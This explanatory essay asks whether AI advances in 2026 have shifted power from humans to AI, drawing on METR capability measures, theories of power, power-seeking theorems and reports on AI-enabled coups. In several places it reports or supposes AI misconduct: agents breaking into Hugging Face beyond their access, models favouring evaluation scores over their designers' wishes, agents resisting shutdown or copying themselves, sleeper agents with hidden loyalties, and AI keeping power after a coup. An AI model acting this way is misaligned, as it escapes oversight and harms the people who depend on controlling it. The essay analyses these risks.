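# Have recent AI advances decisively shifted the balance of power between humans and AI?

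## The claim and the events behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. The most advanced systems improved quickly from 2023 on, and in 2026 some of the people who build and study them began to say publicly that humans were losing control of the technology. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize. On September 15 he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (The Straits Times, *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*). A day earlier the US president, Donald Trump, had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

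The alarm had been growing since July, when a swarm of AI programs made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, researchers resigned from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's rivals, and publicly explained why. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay in which he called for slower development. Trump's posts followed two days later, partly in reply.

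The warnings grew sharper in November, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that AI was helping to speed up AI development at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected that if AI systems began improving AI in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones called an overthrow by May an outlier view and said that most people, even in the AI safety community, put such dangers a few years off. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with all of them, and the Tribune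 quotes him as giving a "0 per cent chance" that AI ends the world by 2030.

These people are often talking about different things. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Trump's longest post, in which he wrote that the US already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the AI companies, and also "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the slogan is right, AI gives enormous power to the country that wins. Somebody could believe that and still agree with Bengio that control is slipping. Bengio spoke of losing control in the present tense but described the worst dangers as possibilities. He said AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world, and he called the destruction of humanity an extreme.

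### Four claims in one

The statement that AI has decisively shifted the balance of power combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI is more capable than it was.
2. AI systems hold power, meaning roughly that they can make things go a certain way even when people resist.
3. The shift cannot be undone.
4. This period is pivotal: choices made now affect the long-run future far more than choices in most other periods.

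Suppose a city buys an AI system to run its electricity grid. In trials on recorded data, the system balances supply and demand better than any engineer, but nobody has connected it to a power station, so it is very capable but has no power over anything. Once the city connects it, the system decides which districts get electricity in a shortage. Engineers can still take over within a minute using manual controls, so the system holds some power, but the city can take it back. Twenty years later, the engineers have retired, the city has scrapped the manual controls, and nobody could run the grid without the system. The city can no longer realistically undo the arrangement. Even so, the period was not pivotal, because this is only one city's grid and people living two centuries later may be no better or worse off because of it.

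A period can be pivotal before AI systems hold any power at all, so the claims don't follow quite the step-by-step order that the example suggests. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi, one of the more worried commentators, considers it realistic, although unlikely, that humanity could "pass the full point of no return" during 2027. This forecast of an irreversible shift implies that the shift has not happened yet. But if a point of no return might be a year away, what people do this year could matter a great deal, even though they have so far lost nothing they can't recover.

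### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a program built around a very large set of adjustable numbers. A company sets these numbers through training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to improve the model's outputs, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The model first learns to predict text. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with the gains in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and takes a long time to show.

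A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in autumn 2026. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers and waits. The agent runs a command, reads the result, and picks the next command until it finishes or runs out of budget.

Alignment means making a system pursue what its makers intend. Training makes this difficult because it rewards high scores, which a model can sometimes get without doing what anyone wanted. Mother Jones reports that frontier models have tended to put good evaluation results ahead of their designers' wishes, most visibly in the Hugging Face attack.

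### How capable the systems have become

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people, mostly software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what follows: for each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With *t* for the time a task takes a human, one can write the agent's chance of success as

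p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take a person two hours, and when it succeeds it is typically several times faster than the person.

A 50% average success rate can include large differences between tasks. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

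METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) lists the later values up to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports the value for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

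| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

The lower rows are much less certain than the upper ones. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left to show where its ability ended, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned readers the measurement was "extremely noisy". On May 8, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A value of 16 hours on those tasks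 is better read as near the limit of what they can measure.

On November 20, METR published an update to its measure, adding tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

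Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research institute Epoch AI has a broader measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Epoch estimates that AI has progressed by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI keeps an internal version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The two estimates use different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the higher number is weak evidence of acceleration, and both are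 consistent with fast, fairly steady progress.

The most striking result comes from mathematics, where one of Anthropic's own mathematicians claimed in November to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, except one well-understood family, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *AI #196*, by thezvi, names the mathematician as Levent Alpöge and treats the matter as settled. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

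A computer check removes most of the doubt about the steps of the proof, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches Riemann's and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Mother Jones reported the proof as a claim, which seems the right word because nobody outside Anthropic has published a check. If the proof holds, an AI model has helped to settle perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That would be strong evidence for the claim about capability, but it would have no direct bearing on the other three claims.

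### What the scores leave out

Reliability is the most obvious gap. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate on an older version of METR's tasks, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Most employers would want better than 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

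The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes through the differences that METR itself listed: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few have tight resource limits, and very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or endanger people, which goes too far. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different absolute levels, and a trend that recurs across different kinds of task is some evidence. But METR also concedes a good part of the criticism, acknowledging that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

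OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is far from even odds on a week of work. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models, including the top two on its index, on its own staff's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

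In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark forecasts badly overstate what AI can do and that the gap grows every month. His claim about what AI can do now is well supported, but his claim about the growing gap is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand to agents, and the company warns that they may have changed the mix as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate doubled between March, when it was 23%, and October.

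Access and resources matter more directly to power. In each of METR's tests, researchers first give the agent tools and a computer. Outside a test, somebody has to grant that access, or the agent has to get it without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Running agents also costs money. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Whoever pays for the agents can stop them by ending payment, unless the agents have found money or computers of their own.

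The scores also do not measure intent. METR's tasks come with a clear goal and success criteria, so the horizon measures how well an agent reaches goals that people set for it. It does not measure which goals the agent would pursue on its own, or whether it would resist an operator who tried to switch it off. Two agents could have the same 40-hour horizon, and one might stop when told to while the other might copy itself to another computer first.

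## What power is, and whether an AI system can have it

People use "power" to mean two things. "Power over" is the ability to make people act, or events go, a certain way despite resistance. A tax office has this power over taxpayers. "Power to" is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present position. Someone with savings, good health and a passport has a lot of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a deep disagreement among theorists about which of the two is the basic notion.

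Neither kind of power is the same as capability, which is what a system can do once it has access and resources. Before anyone connected it to a power station, the city's grid system had plenty of capability but neither kind of power.

### Getting people to act differently

The classic definition of "power over" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as defining power as the probability that somebody in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The condition about resistance separates power from agreement. Someone who wants what everybody else wants will always get his way, but that doesn't show whether he still would if the others disagreed.

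The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wanted something he could measure. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who waves the traffic into a side street does have power, because most of those drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. For Dahl, then, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He wrote the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

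M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

In one of his examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. M is zero when A's action makes no difference, and negative when it makes the outcome less likely, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably leads his son to go swimming instead.

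Suppose an official decides on applications for emergency housing loans, and an AI adviser marks some of them "approve". To measure the adviser's power over her, the office collects 200 borderline applications that the adviser has marked and hides the mark on a random half. If she approves 70 of the 100 applications where she sees the mark and 25 of the 100 where she doesn't, then M = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. On average, the mark turns a refusal into an approval in 45 of every 100 such cases.

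Without hiding the marks, the office can't tell whether the adviser influences the official or only predicts her decisions. Suppose the office buys a different adviser, which has learned from the official's old files to predict what she will do. She approves 95% of the applications it marks. But when the office hides the marks, she still approves 95% of them, so M is zero. Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues used recorded votes to rank 34 US senators by influence. A senator who had no opinions, and always guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way, would have ranked at the top. Dahl called him the chameleon. So if a company reports that its staff follow an AI's advice 95% of the time, that is not by itself evidence that the AI has power over them.

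Signatures are no better as evidence of who holds power. Dahl also describes a company president whose every new policy turns out to have come from the head of sales. The top officials comply as soon as the president announces a policy, but to find out who runs the company, an observer has to look at who initiated the policies. The same applies when a minister announces what an AI system drafted.

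M does not account for resistance, which is part of Weber's definition of power. The office can include it by repeating the experiment after telling the official to disregard the marks. If she can disregard them, her approvals of marked applications fall to 25 in 100 and M drops to zero, so the adviser influenced her only while she let it. If she can't, perhaps because she has 90 seconds for each file or has to justify every departure from the adviser in writing, M stays above zero and the adviser's influence is much closer to power over her.

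M also can't compare different kinds of power. One adviser might have an M of 0.45 over a single official, and another an M of 0.05 over 10,000 officials. Multiplying M by the number of officials gives less than one changed decision for the first adviser and 500 for the second, but this comparison assumes that every decision counts the same. Dahl saw no satisfying general way to combine the strength of an effect with the number of people and the range of actions it covers. This problem matters for AI because one model can advise a very large number of people at once, and an effect too small to notice in any one office could matter more than a strong effect in a few.

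### Setting the agenda and shaping wants

All of this concerns decisions that somebody actually makes. In *Power*, the second edition of his 1974 book, Lukes (2005) counts winning such decisions as only the first of three dimensions of power. The second is control of the agenda, an idea he takes from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. A group has this kind of power if it can keep an issue from coming up for decision. If the housing adviser also sorts the incoming applications, and the official never gets to the bottom of the pile, the adviser affects people whose cases she never sees. An experiment on the cases she does see would not detect this effect.

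The third dimension of power is shaping what people want. Lukes considers it the most effective kind because it prevents conflict from arising. Suppose new officials learn the job by watching which applications the adviser marks. After ten years, their own sincere preferences may match its marks. Nobody resists, and M could be zero even for officials who never see another mark.

But this also describes an office where the adviser was right and everybody came to see it. Lukes accepts that anyone who claims to have found this kind of power has to show what people would otherwise have wanted and how they came to want something else. His best case is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in East Chicago and Gary, two neighboring cities in Indiana. They were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated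 it. For years the company did almost nothing to help or hinder action on pollution, but its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, provides the evidence of what Gary's citizens might otherwise have done. A claim that AI systems are shaping what officials or voters want needs similar evidence from a comparable group of people who don't use them.

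Lukes defines power more narrowly than Dahl. For him, A exercises power over B only when A affects B against B's interests, and where their interests don't conflict he calls it influence. He is unsure whether rational persuasion is a form of power and answers "both yes and no." If the adviser points out that an applicant's income figure is a year old, and the official checks and agrees, the adviser has caused her to decide differently, but the fact about the income convinced her. That answer seems right, and it means that some of an M of 0.45 may be nothing to worry about, though any effect the adviser still has on her decisions when it is wrong is a concern.

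Suppose nobody meant the adviser to favor approvals, and it learned to do so from files from a more lenient decade. Dahl says explicitly that M does not depend on A's intent, so the adviser's M is still 0.45. Lukes also allows, within limits, that people can exercise power without knowing it. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the public even if its managers didn't know of the danger, because they could have found out, but cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anybody suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, the power in the housing office belongs to whoever could have tested the adviser and didn't.

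Intent does matter in practice, because unintended influence is much easier to remove. If the office corrects for the adviser's leniency, the effect disappears and does not come back. A system pursuing more approvals as a goal might respond to the correction by describing weak applications more favorably. Unintended influence is still real, and across 10,000 offices it could be large.

### Power as open options

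AI theorists have mostly worked with power to. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give it a mathematical definition: an agent's power in a given situation is how well it could do there, on average, across many possible goals. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so that a reward *t* steps ahead is worth γ^t of its face value. The power of being in state *s* is then

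POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

*V\** is the most reward an agent could collect from *s* onward if it chose perfectly for the goal *R*, and E is the average over the goals under consideration. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent is already in *s* and gets that reward whatever it does. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, since γ + γ² + γ³ + … adds up to γ/(1 − γ).

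In the simplest case the agent can reach *k* final states, each of which it never leaves once it is there. Let γ be close to 1, so that the future counts almost fully and the steps along the way hardly matter. Let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent goes to whichever final state is best, so its power is the expected value of the largest of *k* random numbers. All *k* of them fall below *x* with probability x^k, and so the expected largest is

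∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

With one reachable state the power is 0.5 rather than zero, because the agent still gets whatever that state is worth, which is one-half on average. With three reachable states the power is 0.75, and with nine it is 0.9. Each additional state adds less than the one before. Going from one state to three adds 0.25, while going from 100 to 300 adds less than 0.01.

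The definition explains why an agent might avoid being switched off without having any survival instinct. Suppose "off" is one final state and the agent can reach three others by staying on. With uniform random rewards, "off" is the best of the four for a quarter of goals, and the agent does better by staying on for the rest. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that does not need uniform rewards. If one branch of the future contains a copy of everything another branch offers, plus more, then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favor the larger branch as favor the smaller one.

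This does not mean that agents seek power by definition. In one of the paper's examples, the more powerful position keeps three final states open, but going there is a detour for an agent that wants either of two of them, and only a third of goals make the detour worthwhile. Companies also try to choose good goals rather than shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify goals that don't reward bad power-seeking. They also caution that the theorems apply to agents that choose perfectly in finite worlds they can fully observe. Real trained systems rarely choose perfectly, so the results do not prove that advanced AI will seek power.

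In an appendix, Turner and colleagues refine their definition of power to account for capability, measuring it relative to the plans an agent can actually find. Anyone can write next week's winning lottery numbers on a ticket, for example, but nobody has the power to win, because nobody knows which numbers they are. The appendix gives an example with five final states. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power score of 0.5, an agent that knows how to reach three of the states scores 0.75, and an agent that has worked out the whole environment scores 5/6, or about 0.83. All three start from the same position, so the differences come entirely from capability. Better models can therefore have more power even without new access, but only up to the limit set by their position, since an agent with a single reachable state scores 0.5 however capable it is.

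The definition has a more serious limitation for a question about the balance of power. It describes one agent in a fixed world, where people respond to the agent according to rules that never change. Suppose an agent could reach nine final states today, but the company's engineers would close off eight of them as soon as they noticed what it was doing. The agent's power is 0.9 if the model leaves out the engineers and 0.5 if it includes their response. Real engineers are harder to model than this, because they change their methods when the agent changes its own. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking by one agent takes power away from others.

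*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes an older formal idea of power as the ability to restrict outcomes, which suits a contest better than "power to" does. Both sides can gain "power to" at once. If an AI system discovers a new medicine, the discovery may give the system and its users more options without anyone losing anything. The balance shifts only if one side's options shrink because of what the other can do.

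### Four systems

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary machines.

| System | Weber | Dahl | Lukes | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Beats an opponent who resists, but only on the board | Forces moves on the board and none off it | None, since a player who loses a friendly game suffers no harm | Many options on the board and none beyond it |
| Autopilot | None while the pilot can switch it off | Near zero, since the pilot would fly the same route | None, since everyone on board wants the same flight | The aircraft could reach many places, but the program can only follow a route |
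| Trading algorithm | Little, since others can refuse its prices and the exchange can halt it | Above zero, since other traders react to its orders | The firm's power, if the trades cause harm that the firm could have foreseen | Money opens many options, but the program can only buy and sell |
| Agent with a company's passwords | Considerable, if it can lock the staff out | Zero until it uses them to change what people do | The power of whoever gave it the passwords, if they could have foreseen the harm | High, if it can plan well enough to use them |

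Winning a contest under agreed rules is a capability, and it becomes power over the loser only when the loser can't walk away. A chess engine plays far better than any person, and its opponents resist it in every game. But they have agreed to play, they can leave when they are losing, and nothing that happens on the board restricts what they can do afterwards.

Whether an autopilot has power over the people on a plane depends on whether the pilot can switch it off. Several hundred people accept that it keeps them in the air because the pilot can take over in a second. If the switch fails and the autopilot trims against the pilot every time she pulls on the controls, it has power over everyone on board in Weber's sense, leaving aside whether it has a will. The failure doesn't make the program any more capable, so it would be a mistake to look for a shift of power only in the newest and most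 capable models.

The trading algorithm is the clearest case of influence that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Its orders move prices, and the prices change what thousands of people buy and sell. By Dahl's measure, it may well have more power than the housing adviser. It would keep very little of that power if people resisted, because other traders can decline to deal with it and its owners can close the account.

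The definitions differ most on an AI agent that has the passwords to a company's email, payroll and servers but has used them only for routine maintenance. Dahl measures power by changes in what people do, and this agent hasn't changed what anybody does yet. But he also distinguishes the base of somebody's power, the resources they could draw on, from the means by which they use it. The base is inert until somebody exploits it. The passwords are an enormous base. If the agent could use them to change everyone else's passwords, it could win a future conflict with the staff, and Weber's and Turner's definitions both count that ability as power now. Lukes similarly distinguishes possessing power from exercising it. Safety researchers worry mostly about possession, which is reasonable because a company needs to take back a password before somebody misuses it. Because power can be held without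 being used, we can't determine how much of it AI systems have from records of what they have done so far.

### The argument that AI has no will

A common argument holds that AI systems cannot have power, however much they do. Weber defines power as carrying out one's own will, and on this argument an AI system has no will of its own, because its goals come from its training and from the instructions of whoever runs it. Whatever it brings about is therefore an exercise of those people's power, just as a crane's strength is at its operator's disposal. Turner and colleagues raise the possibility that fears of power-seeking AI come from picturing machines as people, and cite several skeptics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell.

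The origin of an AI system's goals is weak evidence about who holds its power. People get their goals from their genes, parents and schools, but we still regard a prime minister's power as her own. The comparison with a crane is better, but a crane is a mere tool because it stops when the operator lets go of the lever. Whether an AI agent stops depends on the agent and its controls, and knowing where its goals came from doesn't settle that.

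Corporations suggest that power does not require a will. US Steel had power over Gary, but according to an activist whom Crenson quotes, its executives would nod sympathetically, agree that the pollution was terrible, and then do nothing. We can see that the company kept the air dirty for years without finding a will to pollute in any executive's mind or in a mind belonging to the company itself. Lukes states explicitly that groups and institutions can exercise power that is not reducible to particular individuals' decisions. If a company can have power because of its effects, it is hard to see why software could not.

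Lukes would probably reject that last step, and his reason is the strongest objection to it. A corporation consists of people who could have organized themselves to act differently. Lukes requires this because, for him, the point of saying that somebody has power is to hold them responsible. Where no one could have acted otherwise, he speaks of structural determination instead. He also quotes the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used the word "fate" for events beyond the control of any identifiable group able to decide and to foresee the consequences. On this view, if an AI system did great harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, the harm would be a misfortune, like an earthquake, and not an exercise of power by anyone.

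This is persuasive as an account of blame, but the balance of power depends on who can get their way. If a thief, a rival firm or a program locks a company's staff out of their own servers, the staff have lost control of them, whether or not anyone is to blame. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, but he said he did so because these were plenty to handle and were where the interest of social theory lay. He did not argue that power relations with other things were impossible.

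Power requires steering toward an outcome as well as overcoming resistance. A flood overcomes resistance, but nobody speaks of a balance of power between a town and its river, because a flood does not look for another way in when the town builds a wall. An agent that tries a second route when someone closes the first, and then a third, is steering toward an outcome, and people have to plan for its responses as they would for an opponent's. Researchers can test for this kind of "will" by blocking an agent and watching what it does next, without settling whether the system is conscious or wants anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not stop at the limits of the access they had.

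Most AI systems that make decisions today do so by delegation, meaning that somebody lets them decide but keeps both the right and the means to take the decision back. People can easily lose the means while keeping the right. If a company gives an agent its passwords and somebody else can still change them, the company has only delegated. If the agent's account becomes the only one that can change them, the company still legally owns its servers but can no longer count on regaining control of them.

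## Power moving to people who own AI, and power moving to AI itself

A company that can no longer change its own passwords has lost power, but it isn't obvious who has gained it. The firm that built the AI agent may have gained it if that firm can still retrain the agent. If nobody can retrain the agent, then the agent itself has gained the power. Describing a balance between "humans" and "AI" hides this difference because it treats each as a single side.

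The most capable AI systems belong to rival companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as close competitors, and each trains its own models. Their models might act together in a conflict with people, but people could also use one company's model to check another's. Copies of a single model would more plausibly act as one side, since they share the same training. The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that many agents can work toward the same goal.

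People are at least as divided. When Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, he meant a contest between countries. People in the losing country would take little comfort in humans still being in charge.

### Who can switch it off, and at what cost

Suppose a delivery firm employs 300 dispatchers, who decide which van goes where. They have some power over the owner because a strike would stop the vans. The owner replaces them with an AI system from an outside supplier. For the first year, she could change suppliers or rehire the dispatchers within a week. Power has moved from the dispatchers to her, and the AI system has gained none. Across a society, this kind of change moves power from most people to those who own or command AI.

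Ten years later, nobody at the firm knows how to dispatch. Switching the system off would stop deliveries for four months and bankrupt the owner, so she gives way when she disagrees with it. She gained power when the system replaced her dispatchers but has since lost it, even though she is still far richer than they are. If the supplier can retrain the system at any time, the supplier now has power over her. Power has moved to the AI system only if the supplier can't change it either.

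Power can also move directly to an AI system, rather than first to an owner who then grows dependent on it. An agent that locks a company's staff out of their servers takes power from everyone there at once, including the owner.

One way to tell these transfers apart is to ask who can replace, retrain or switch off the system, and who bears the cost of doing so. An owner acting in her own interest removes the system only when leaving it on would harm her more than removing it would cost. If removal would cost $50 million, up from about a week's trouble in the first year, the system or whoever controls it can go against her wishes as long as the harm to her stays below $50 million.

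*H* counts only the harm to the owner. If the system sends vans fast past a school to save a minute, it endangers the children, and she may leave it running even though she could easily remove it. She then has power over the neighborhood's residents, who can't switch the system off, while the AI has no power over her.

### Seizing a country with very few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. The argument has five steps:

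1. Anyone who seizes or holds power needs many people to cooperate. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, and this limits what a leader can do.
3. AI systems that surpass top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, together with military robots, could replace them.
4. Somebody could make these systems loyal to a single person, openly or in secret.
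5. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

If all five hold, a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could seize power while most of the country opposed it. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies.

A chief executive who has replaced his researchers with AI systems that obey only him could tell them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would then build it into the generation after that, and so on until models with the loyalty reach the army. As evidence, Davidson and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that somebody can plant a hidden goal, but not that it would survive several generations of models and an army's testing.

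Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. They conclude that a plotter would not need to automate the whole army. But it also means that plotters have often managed with few active helpers, as long as everyone else held back, and it isn't clear why a battalion of robots would make a human army more likely to hold back. AI might make more difference after a coup, when the new ruler has to govern a country whose civil servants and workers can go on strike.

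Exclusive access is the step that least matches present conditions, because several companies have models of similar ability. As long as that remains true, a government facing a plot could use one company's systems against another's. Davidson and colleagues expect the leading project to pull much further ahead once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, so this protection might not last.

The strongest objection is that the AI systems might not obey. A coup leader can't easily use people to supervise them, because most people oppose what he is doing. He has to trust the systems, even though OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents out of Hugging Face. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might try anyway, and the systems could keep the power for themselves. In the online discussion of the report, one participant asks how to classify a coup in which the leader believes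 he is in charge, but the AI systems are only using him for now and will almost certainly end up in control. If he can't replace, retrain or switch off the systems without losing power, then power has moved to AI.

Another participant suggests that a human takeover could be the best available outcome, because it might prevent an AI takeover. If rule by one person would destroy 10% of the value of the future and rule by AI would destroy all of it, a coup that removed the risk of an AI takeover would do less expected harm whenever that risk was above 10%. A reply in the same discussion is that AI systems would hand power back to the leader mostly in cases where they were obedient anyway, and in those cases an AI takeover was already unlikely.

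As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI systems are obedient, and that a successful human coup is a 10% loss and an AI takeover a 100% loss. If somebody attempts a coup, obedient systems give him the country and disobedient ones keep it, so the average loss is 55%. If nobody attempts a coup, obedient systems take nothing and disobedient ones at worst take over, so the average loss is at most 50%. On these assumptions, attempting a coup protects nobody, because it raises the average loss.

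### When states and firms no longer need workers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how most people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and because they affect whether leaders stay in power, for example by voting.

Next they suppose that AI can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. In their example, a system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The firm stops hiring juniors, later lays off the ones it has, and then replaces managers as the systems improve. Competitors that refuse to do the same go out of business. In the end, almost all income comes from owning AI and other capital rather than from people's work.

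Drago and Laine compare an AI-rich state with one that lives on oil. Many oil states suffer from the "resource curse". Because their money doesn't come from taxing citizens, they do worse than countries with more varied economies at improving ordinary people's lives. The AI-rich state would have the same weak incentive to pay for schools or welfare, and firms would have little reason to pay wages.

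The loss could be permanent because money would then buy talent more reliably. An investor today has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to judge and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. With AI that replaces labor, anyone with enough money could run copies of the best researcher, and a gifted newcomer could no longer beat people who started out rich. Drago and Laine also don't expect politics to reduce the inequality. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which attributes past large reductions to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

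Norway is a counterexample to the resource curse, since it has a great deal of oil and looks after its people well. Drago and Laine use it as their best-case scenario, a rich and comfortable society that hardly changes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so its voters had a say in where the money went. This suggests that the curse depends on a country's institutions when the money arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and can strike. Norway's success is only modest reassurance, because every country so far has needed its people's labor.

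A better objection is that people can vote. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Drago and Laine's second reason for serving people would therefore still apply after the end of work, as long as votes count. A leader who considers ignoring an election today has to worry about a general strike and about soldiers refusing orders. He could worry much less if AI had replaced the workers and the soldiers. The two arguments therefore support each other, because the intelligence curse gives leaders a reason to neglect people, and an AI-enabled coup could let them get away with ignoring people's votes.

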